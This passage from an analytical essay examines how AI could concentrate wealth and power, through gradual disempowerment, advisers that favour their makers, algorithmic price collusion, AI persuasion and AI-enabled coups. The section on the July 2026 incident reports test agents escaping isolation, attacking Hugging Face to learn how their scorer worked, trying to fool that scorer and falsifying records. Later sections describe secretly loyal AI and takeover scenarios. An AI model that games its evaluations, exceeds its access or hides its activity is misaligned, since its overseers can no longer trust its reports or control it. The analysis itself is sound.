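The law is a further obstacle, because courts treat software as property, so a bank account or a server contract normally needs a person or company behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI systems act through "A-corps", corporations with human owners. To the objection that A-corps would hasten people's loss of power to AI, it replies that the returns from automation will flow somewhere with or without A-corps, and that the safeguards will have to be political. It also argues that an owner won't normally let the company's assets serve the AI's private goal. This protects people only while the owner can tell what the company is doing.

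Competition gives people little reason to let AI systems own anything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes published online, observes that people can let AI systems earn as much as possible without supervision and still own the proceeds. If AI systems were paid wages, developers could quickly build more computers to run more of them, and the extra supply might push wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%.

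### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files anyway. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

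Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Within hours, they had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they didn't rely on it because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

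| Step towards lasting control of wealth | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised task | About 700 agents did so |
| Cooperating with other systems | Hundreds worked on shared projects, and some risked failing their own exercise to help the group |
| Hiding the activity | About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale |
| Acquiring assets | The agents were mainly seeking a passing score |
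| Keeping assets for years | The episode lasted less than a week |

The incident provides strong evidence for the first two steps, weak evidence for the third, and almost none for the last two. An agent that stops running after a few days cannot hold a fortune, and these agents used computers that OpenAI provided and could switch off.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Their inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training or a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) discusses what the company still hasn't disclosed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and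 possibly the last.

That warning is about control of AI in general, but it also applies to companies. A company might judge an AI manager by its reported profit, as OpenAI judged the agents by their test scores. If the manager can falsify the accounts more easily than earn the profit, the same behaviour would deceive the company's owners.

### Firms and funds that run themselves

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system stealing or hoarding. In its account, markets serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance through strikes and boycotts, but more because firms need people as workers and customers. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and most of them get their money from work. If AI replaced that work, people would lose both their wages and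 the influence they had because firms needed them.

Competition would then push firms to hand over decisions to AI. Suppose two firms start with equal sales. One has people approve every major decision and grows by 5% a year, while the other leaves everything to AI and grows by 10%. The second firm has 72% of their combined sales after 20 years and 91% after 50. Investors who prefer human oversight would own a shrinking part of the industry, even if no one decided to abolish that oversight.

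*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well than work done without AI, the economy could drift away from what people want even while every firm still has human staff.

Owners could lose control while getting richer on paper. Imagine a family that tells the AI managers of its $1 billion fund to maximise the fund's value. The fund grows by 10% a year and is worth $10.8 billion after 25 years. Whenever the family asks to withdraw money, the managers produce forecasts showing that waiting would be better, and nobody in the family can find the flaw in them. Official statistics would show that the family's wealth had grown more than tenfold, although the family has never spent any of it or chosen an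 investment.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep or even improve their standard of living but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose AI systems direct 1% of all spending towards goals of their own, and this spending grows by 20% a year while people's spending grows by 2%. After 28 years, AI systems would direct half of all spending, and people would spend 74% more than at the start. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

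### Criticism of gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people will still own the capital when wages disappear. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of assets, and AI can invest it well on their behalf. Most people own little, so power is likely to become concentrated among a few people. The critic guesses that this outcome and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than one in which AI does what its developers intend and all humans still lose power. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Gradual Disempowerment* also considers power concentration the more robust version of the argument.

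If the critic's objection is right, people's loss of wages still concentrates wealth, but capable AI causes it and misalignment adds little. The estimate for capability already includes that loss, so counting it again under misalignment would double its weight.

In the online discussion *Also very rough response*, defenders of the paper reply that property depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry, so everyone would depend more on the state once wages were gone. They also mention rules that keep most savers from investing in private AI developers. Another participant answers that these rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules would concentrate wealth among the few people who can invest.

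The defenders are more persuasive when they argue that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has very little say in how the government collects or spends them. Similarly, AI systems might serve a company or ministry as an institution while its nominal head approves whatever they propose. A commenter objects that kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew the same could happen to them. On this view, the royal precedent looks more like an open takeover by AI than a gradual loss of control.

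The critic also doubts that the most powerful people would let themselves lose control. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and with truthful AI advisers they would see the danger and could agree to avoid it. The defenders reply that even a small group may fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation. They add that some leaders might accept a bargain that makes them rich for a hundred years and then leaves everything to their AI. If a few did, their rivals would be under pressure to make similar deals to keep up.

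The argument is also weak on timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A slow loss of control would also give people time to notice it and respond. Partial misalignment might not last that long either, because developers would assign millions of AI systems to work on the problem. These systems would steadily improve alignment if they were good enough, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be a conventional AI takeover rather than a gradual loss of control.

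The critic does describe a version that seems plausible, in which about 20 developers compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them and takes over more of their decisions, and people who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* acknowledges disagreement about how serious the problem is but considers it potentially very important. Both sides rely mostly on analogies, so the argument supports a small but very uncertain probability. Most of that probability is of control by AI rather than of power concentrating among people.

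### Advisers that favour their makers

AI advice could favour a few firms even if nobody loses control of a company. 80,000 Hours warns that AI advisers may favour the companies that built them simply because nobody considered how training might bias their advice.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, each connected to one AI model. They also told the models which model they were, sometimes falsely. The models favoured the option connected to their stated identity 65.6% of the time, and 64.9% of the time when instructed to be neutral. Yet GPT-4o had shown no preference in a word-association test that didn't state its identity. So a developer that merely tells a model its name, as most do, could create this bias by accident. However, the differences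 in ratings were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and both models are now old.

Newer models show a similar bias, but it varies by company. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested how 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. AI judges scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper compared each company's models with the others, allowing for differences between models, stories, prompts and judges. On a scale where 0 means no bias towards the maker and 1 means total bias, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias.

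Finke and Casper cannot say why. The companies may have intended the bias, which would make it misuse and, if it were extreme and hidden, a secret loyalty. It could also be an accident, for example if training data included employees' flattering descriptions of their employer. Or the models may have learned during training to protect their makers. Each of the four companies' newest model was its least biased, perhaps because developers are improving or because newer models recognise tests more often. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely today's kind of AI is to reach human-level intelligence by 2035. When the question mentioned the model's maker, Claude Opus 4.7 gave an answer about 3% higher, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one about 4% lower.

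A simple model shows when such a bias would concentrate a market. Two firms sell equally good software, and each also provides an AI adviser. Every year, customers ask their current supplier's adviser which product to buy and follow its advice. Unbiased advisers recommend each product half the time, so the firms split the market equally. If both advisers choose their own maker's product 65.6% of the time, the market still settles at half each, because the biases cancel out. If only firm A's adviser is biased, A's share x settles where

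x = 0.656x + 0.5(1 − x),

which gives 59%. If only a fifth of customers follow the advice and the rest choose at random, A gets 52%.

In this model, the effect depends on the difference in bias between firms. The two most biased sets of models in Finke and Casper's study came from xAI and DeepSeek, which have much less revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI. The bias could therefore slightly reduce concentration among developers. Bias would be more harmful if every AI adviser favoured AI companies in general, for instance when voters asked about taxing those companies, because the biases would add up instead of cancelling out.

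An adviser's influence can also grow without any change in its bias. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an adviser gains power as users stop second-guessing it. Suppose 4% of its recommendations are slanted and a user always notices the slant in those she checks. If she checks half of them, she follows slanted advice in 2% of her decisions. If she later checks only one in twenty, that rises to 3.8%. A safety test before release would miss this increase, because it comes from a change in her behaviour.

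### How unreliable AI can reduce concentration

Misalignment that people can see makes AI less profitable. Suppose an AI system saves a firm $20 per task, but one task in 200 goes wrong and costs $2,000. The failures cost $10 per task on average, so half the saving disappears. At one failure in 100, the firm gains nothing and has no reason to use the system.

The firm could instead pay people $8 per task to check the work. If they catch every failure in time, the firm keeps $12 of the $20. Unreliable AI thus leaves more income with workers than reliable AI would. Suppose reliable AI would raise the capital share of national income by 10 percentage points, and unreliable AI by only 6. If ownership is as unequal as in the earlier illustration, each of those points adds 0.35 points to the top 1%'s share of income, so that share rises by 2.1 points instead of 3.5.

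But checking can also favour large firms. If a monitoring system costs $2 million a year, a bank with 10 million tasks pays 20 cents per task. A credit union with 50,000 tasks pays $40 per task, twice what the AI saves. The credit union must do without AI or buy the service from a large provider. Safety rules that required such monitoring would strengthen this effect. Visible misalignment can therefore limit owners' total gains while moving business from small firms to large ones.

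Unreliable AI is also a poor tool for seizing power. Suppose a man with $200 billion could gain another $100 billion by using AI to take over rival companies, but would lose his whole fortune if the AI turned on him. The plan makes money on average only if the chance of betrayal is below one in three, and most people would want much better odds before risking everything they owned. The July incident gives him a reason to expect worse odds, since OpenAI set out to keep its agents apart and hundreds of them were working together within days. But his decision depends on the risk he perceives, so he will go ahead if he trusts a system whose misalignment he hasn't noticed.

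## Tracing the effects of deliberate misuse

Fear of betrayal might stop a billionaire from staking his whole fortune on an AI takeover of his rivals. It would hardly stop a landlord who wants slightly higher rents, or a fraudster who has little to lose. To judge whether such misuse concentrates wealth, one has to ask who gains, how much they gain, whether they can keep it, and whether the money ends up in fewer hands or merely in different ones. For the richest 1%, the answers combine into

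change in the group's share ≈ (what its members gain and keep − what they lose) / all household wealth.

If a con man takes $1 billion from a billionaire and thereby joins the richest 1%, that group's share of wealth doesn't change. If he takes it from 100,000 pensioners instead, the share rises by about 0.0005 percentage points.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two hotels each earn $100,000 a month while both charge high rates. If one cuts its rates, it earns $150,000 that month, but the other then cuts too, and both earn $60,000 a month from then on. Let δ be what a dollar next month is worth today. In thousands of dollars, keeping rates high pays if

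100/(1 − δ) ≥ 150 + 60δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 0.56. A dollar next month is normally worth about 99 cents today, so neither hotel gains by cutting its rates, even if the managers have never spoken. The difficulty is that each manager must expect the other to retaliate, and people often fail to reach that understanding from prices alone.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could reach it by trial and error. Two simulated firms used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for every price in every situation. With 15 possible prices and a memory of both firms' last prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated one of them:

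new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next period).

With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, an old estimate of 100, a profit of 6 and a best next estimate of 110 give a new estimate of 101.6. The programs first chose prices at random, then gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

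Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. Two firms averaged 85%, three firms 64% and four firms 56%. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to high prices within five to seven periods. The cut lost money for the firm that made it in more than 95% of cases. When the programs put little weight on future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared, as the theory predicts.

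This software was too slow for most real markets. In a typical setting, it took 850,000 periods to stabilize, or 97 years if prices change every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on GPT-4 in the same kind of market and told each to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw up to 100 periods of past prices and could leave notes for themselves. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, running the market 21 times for 300 periods with each. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to a monopolist's when the instructions simply repeated that profit mattered most, and were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

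Fish and colleagues also replaced some of the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and those agents then set substantially higher prices. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

Real firms differ from each other more than two agents built on the same model do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the agents.

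| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

So high prices are most likely where a few similar firms can see each other's prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) likewise finds that results depend on how firms deploy their agents and which rivals those agents face, so a regulator could not judge an agent by its model and instructions alone. Keppo and colleagues also cite some evidence from real markets, a study by Assad and others in which pricing software raised margins only where every local competitor had adopted it.

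### Pricing software in court

A firm deliberately misuses pricing software when it notices that the software has learned to keep prices high and carries on using it, or when it and its competitors knowingly feed their data into a shared program. Installing the software in good faith is not misuse, even if the software later learns to do this. American antitrust law mostly targets agreements, so it has trouble with a firm that notices and carries on. The lawsuits so far are largely about shared programs.

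The largest of these cases concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants claim that the company used confidential data from competing landlords to help them keep rents artificially high. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The money comes from 41 property companies, which deny wrongdoing, and the case against RealPage continues, according to *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* (Realtid). RealPage has settled with the Justice Department, but a court has let several states' claims proceed, according to *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026).

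Whether algorithmic price-fixing cases survive has often depended on shared data. Courts dismissed earlier claims when plaintiffs could not allege that the software pooled competitors' confidential information (Holland & Knight, 2026). An appeals court upheld one of these dismissals, in a case about Las Vegas hotels. In July 2026, however, another appeals court revived a similar case about casino hotels in Atlantic City. It was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing go forward, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The ruling only allows the guests who sued to try to prove their case.

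Collusion concentrates wealth by moving money from customers to owners, but the amounts are modest. American households spend very roughly $20 trillion a year. If software raised prices by 5% on a tenth of that spending, profits would rise by about $100 billion a year. If investors value companies at 20 times their profits, the total value of shares would rise by $2 trillion. The top 1% own about 51% of shares, so their share of household wealth would rise from 32.5% to 32.7%. If prices rose by 5% on half of all spending, it would rise to about 33.5%. Both figures are too high, since they ignore taxes and lost sales.

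Collusion can also keep weaker firms in business. When Calvano and colleagues gave one firm lower costs than the other, the less efficient firm received a disproportionate share of the gain from high prices. Owners as a group would then be richer, but one firm would be less likely to take over the industry.

### Theft and fraud

The FBI's internet crime centre received reports of about $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. That is less than 0.01% of American household wealth, and AI probably played little part in most of these crimes. At that rate, criminals would need about 112 years to take 1% of that wealth. Many victims never report their losses, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, every victim were outside the top 1%, and all the money went abroad, the top 1%'s share of wealth would rise by only about 0.03 percentage points a year.

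AI could increase these losses because it could talk to victims, which fraudsters have always needed people to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions scams as one kind of abuse that a shortage of human workers has held back. In one of its experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Compared with a conversation about something else, a chat with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. This is only indirect evidence about scams, because giving a few pence to a well-known charity is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

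Even a large increase in fraud might not create large fortunes. If AI makes scams cheap, many gangs will run them and compete for the same victims. Each gang must also hide its money from banks, the police and other criminals. Banks have to buy better defences, so part of the gain could go to AI developers. Noah Smith expects this kind of adversarial demand to keep the leading firms profitable.

Thieves may also take from the rich. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. A theft like that moves wealth from one large holder to another, and it would take more than 1,200 of them to move 1% of American household wealth.

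Stealing an AI model can even spread economic power, because a competitor gains the model while the victim keeps it. Suppose investors value a developer at $1 trillion because its model is a year ahead of all others. Thieves copy the model and sell it to five competitors, who cut their prices, and the developer's value falls to $600 billion. Its founders lose a fortune, but its customers save money. The result would be different if a single government stole the model and kept it to itself, or if the thefts led to strict limits on who may use advanced AI.

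### Manipulating what people believe

A group that could change a tax law by deceiving voters would gain far more than any fraudster. A 1% annual tax on the wealth of the American top 1% would raise about $605 billion a year if nobody avoided it, which is 36 times the losses the FBI recorded. Open lobbying and election spending are ordinary politics, but the same tools could serve a covert campaign.

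Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence on how persuasive AI has become. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a chat about a neutral topic.

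Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and coaching did not close the gap. The debaters trailed even though they had helped choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the AI had to write at about the same speed and length as the debaters, it only tied with coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell when their partner made many false claims, which would help a dishonest campaign.

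Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If a campaign held full conversations with a tenth of all voters, average agreement would shift by about 1.3 points at first, and about 0.2 points of that shift would remain several months later. A campaign could avoid most of this loss by acting just before a vote, and the resulting law might last for decades after people had changed their minds.

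These results are hard to apply to real policy, however. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. A small change in agreement may not change anyone's vote. Opponents can also use AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer groups. But if both sides depend on the same few models, the developers gain influence because they can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for.

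### Seizing an institution and then its assets

Whoever controls a government can take other people's property through taxes, licences, contracts or confiscation. Seizing power has always required many helpers. In August 1991, the plotters against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but troops did not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days.

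Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants who will carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do that work, a small group or even one person could seize power without persuading many others. The report argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to try, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

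Suppose each helper independently has a 10% chance of refusing or informing the authorities, and one refusal is enough to stop the plot. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.5% with 50 helpers (0.9^50) and 59% with five. In reality, people's decisions depend on what others do, and a plot can survive some refusals. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out.

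Forethought identifies three ways AI would raise the risk. The first is open loyalty, where an institution's AI workforce obeys its leader instead of the law. The second is exclusive access, which would give a few people planning, hacking or weapons-development abilities that nobody else could match. The third is secret loyalty, where someone deliberately trains an AI system to have a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

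A secret loyalty would let a plotter get around the checks people make before handing over power. No parliament would knowingly let a company's chief executive command the army's AI systems, but it might buy systems that had passed every test and were still secretly loyal to him. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies. It also warns that they could pass the loyalty on to the AI systems they help to build, so that it reached the government or the armed forces several generations later. Finke and Casper found that some models slightly favour their makers, but this is far milder than a secret loyalty.

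Control of an institution doesn't automatically bring control of the economy. A group that seized an AI developer worth $1 trillion would hold the equivalent of about 0.5% of American household wealth, and much less if customers and chip suppliers left. Seizing the government could in principle give the group access to nearly all the assets in the country, but investors would move money abroad and many businesses would lose value.

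### Objections to the seizure argument

History is the most obvious reason for doubt. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups and rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. But those governments all needed human soldiers and officials, so their record is weaker evidence about governments that don't. It still matters for as long as people hold most of the important posts.

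The argument also assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts at the skills needed to take power, and that armed forces will rely on it. Armies have good reasons to test such systems carefully, buy them from several suppliers and keep people in command, but competition with a foreign power could push them to move faster. Almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose from a successful seizure of power, so there should be wide support for audits and better security at AI companies. But the people in charge could remove those safeguards once they became inconvenient.

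A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who tried to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power themselves, because he could no longer use other people to keep those systems under control. Some attempts would then end with AI systems in charge instead of the plotters.

These objections don't rule out a seizure, but together they make its probability very uncertain. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so the case that someone could rests on reasoning and historical comparison.

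### Frequent misuse and rare seizures

| Kind of misuse | Likelihood | Scale | Durability | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion through pricing software | High | About 0.2 points on the top 1%'s share of wealth if prices rise 5% on a tenth of spending | Years, until a lawsuit or a new competitor ends it | Good in simulations, thin for real markets |
| Theft and fraud | Certain | At most about 0.03 points a year, even at ten times recorded losses | Often short | Fair for total losses, poor for the part due to AI |
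| Manipulation | High for attempts, unknown for changes in law | From nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Months for opinions, possibly decades for laws | Strong experiments, weak evidence about real politics |
| Seizure of a government | Low and very uncertain | Possibly more than 30 points | Possibly decades | Arguments and historical comparisons |

Fraud at that rate would add about 0.6 percentage points to the top 1%'s share of household wealth over 20 years, and collusion would add another 0.2, for a total of 0.8. If a few people seized the government and took half of everyone's assets, including those of the rich, the top 1% would hold 66% of household wealth, an increase of about 34 points. A seizure with a 2.4% chance of happening in those 20 years would therefore add as much, on average, as fraud and collusion that are certain to happen.

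The chance could be lower than that, because a plot has to succeed at several steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone tries in the next 20 years, a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds, a 50% chance that the winners then take that much wealth, and a 60% chance that they keep it for at least three years. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 0.6% chance, or an average effect of only 0.2 points. The average effect of fraud and collusion would be four times as large.

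Fraud and collusion matter far less for the chance of a severe rise, defined as the top 1% holding at least half of all household wealth for three years. They would raise the share from 32.5% to 33.3%, well short of that level. The seizure would bring the share to that level in every case where it succeeded and lasted, so it would add the full 0.6 percentage points to the probability. If AI made an attempt three times as likely to succeed, the seizure would add 1.8 percentage points.

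## Checking whether restricted access to powerful AI favours a few

Precautions against misaligned AI and misuse can also concentrate wealth. A developer or government that fears harm from a powerful system may limit who can build or use it, and the firms permitted to do so can then do things that their competitors can't. This concentrates economic power only if the advantage is worth money, those firms keep the money instead of passing it on to customers, and the gains outlast the restriction.

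### Who had access in 2026, and for how long

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and instead offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and mentions over 40 other organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by that standard makes sense for security, but it favours organisations that are already large.

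On 9 June, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic was opening Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to everyone. The exclusive period for most work had therefore lasted nine weeks, plus several weeks when some partners used the model before its launch. For hacking, it has lasted more than seven months. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2, the latest public version, and Mythos 5.2, the latest restricted version, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. A firm without special access seems to lose little unless its work involves computer security or sensitive biology.

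OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra, planning a general release but keeping the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, writes that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

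Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, has two tiers, Blue and Red. In November, OpenAI gave selected Red-tier customers a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Calif and Cisco as early users. On one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. So approved customers of the same programme could have very different tools.

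| Capability | Who could use it | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities of Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Nine weeks from the launch |
| Advanced hacking with Mythos models | Vetted organisations | More than seven months so far |
| Astra's advanced cyber functions | Unnamed testers first, with Blue customers to follow | Since the launch, with access widening in stages |

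### What the partners gained

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compares 13 Glasswing firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, so they might have improved anyway, but Mosk finds no similar effect when he repeats the comparison as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

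These are gains in security work, and Mosk does not estimate whether they raised sales or profits. Customers might pay more for software that suffers fewer attacks. But both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' flaws a month within three months of disclosure. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change. A drop in attacks may also take longer to appear, since criminals had probably prepared many of the later attacks before April.

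Independent researchers who sell the flaws they find to software companies lost some business. Mosk estimates that someone who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than a researcher who had not worked on it. These researchers found more flaws in other firms' code instead, and they were no more likely to stop working. Even those who had worked mostly on Glasswing firms' code lost only about one reported flaw every two years.

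Companies that sell security are the most likely to benefit commercially. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a programme that lets vetted security firms use OpenAI's models to protect their customers. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the partners. IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco also belong to Glasswing. A small security firm outside both programmes has to use weaker tools to compete with these companies.

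The developers gain too. OpenAI considers sales of cyber defence a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini. Noahpinion expects defenders to keep paying for the best models even if restrictions keep those models away from attackers. However, Anthropic charged $25 per million words or word fragments of input to Mythos Preview, and charges $8 for Mythos 5.2. This 68% price cut suggests the restriction has not let Anthropic keep prices high, though its costs may also have fallen.

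### What a lead is worth

Suppose exclusive use of a model earns $30 billion a year. A four-month lead would then be worth $10 billion, and the nine weeks before Fable 5 would be worth about $5 billion.

If 50 firms shared the $10 billion equally, each would get $200 million, or $50 million if 200 firms shared it. Competition among them could reduce these gains further. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to Glasswing, so none of them gained an advantage over the other two in selling cloud services. Much of the benefit could go to their customers, while smaller and foreign competitors could fall behind.

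The direct effect on the distribution of household wealth is tiny. Even if the richest 1% of Americans received the whole $10 billion, their share would rise by about 0.005 percentage points. If the restriction were permanent and investors valued the $30 billion in annual profits at 20 times that amount, stocks would gain $600 billion. If stock ownership were distributed as it is today, the top 1%'s share of household wealth would rise by about 0.06 percentage points.

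A temporary lead matters more if it wins customers who stay. Suppose a firm uses its four-month lead to win business that earns $5 billion in profit in the first year afterwards, and loses a fifth of that business each year. The later profits add up to $25 billion (5/0.2), which is more than the lead itself was worth. A future study would be most useful if it measured whether any Glasswing partner gained customers this way.

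### Developers that compete with their customers

A developer has a further reason to restrict access to a model if its own products compete with those of the companies seeking access. Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans software for flaws, now runs on Mythos 5.2. If the maker of a rival scanner fails Anthropic's vetting, it has to compete using a weaker model.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when a developer profits from giving competitors worse service. In his model this pays if

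αmu(1 − u + r) > pρη/q.

The left side is the gain from winning competitors' customers. It depends on how strongly the AI model affects a product's quality (α), the developer's profit margin (m), its market share (u) and each rival's share (r). The right side is the income the developer loses when competitors stop buying access. It depends on the access fee (p), the chance that a rival buys access (ρ), how readily rivals leave when service gets worse (η) and the quality they receive (q).

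If α = 0.5, m = 2, u = 0.4 and r = 0.1, with money in arbitrary units, the left side is 0.28. With p = 0.3, ρ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the right side is 0.20, so worse service is profitable. If rivals can switch to another developer twice as readily (η = 1), the right side rises to 0.40 and worse service is no longer profitable.

Besanson thinks withholding a whole class of models gives a more durable advantage than slow service, because competition among ordinary models doesn't erode it. The advantage can still shrink when other developers build restricted models of their own. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber five months later. Besanson's model has only one developer, so it leaves out this competition, and his estimates for real companies depend on assumed values.

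### Pauses that held back the leaders

Restrictions can also cost the leading developers money. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. Anthropic explains in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

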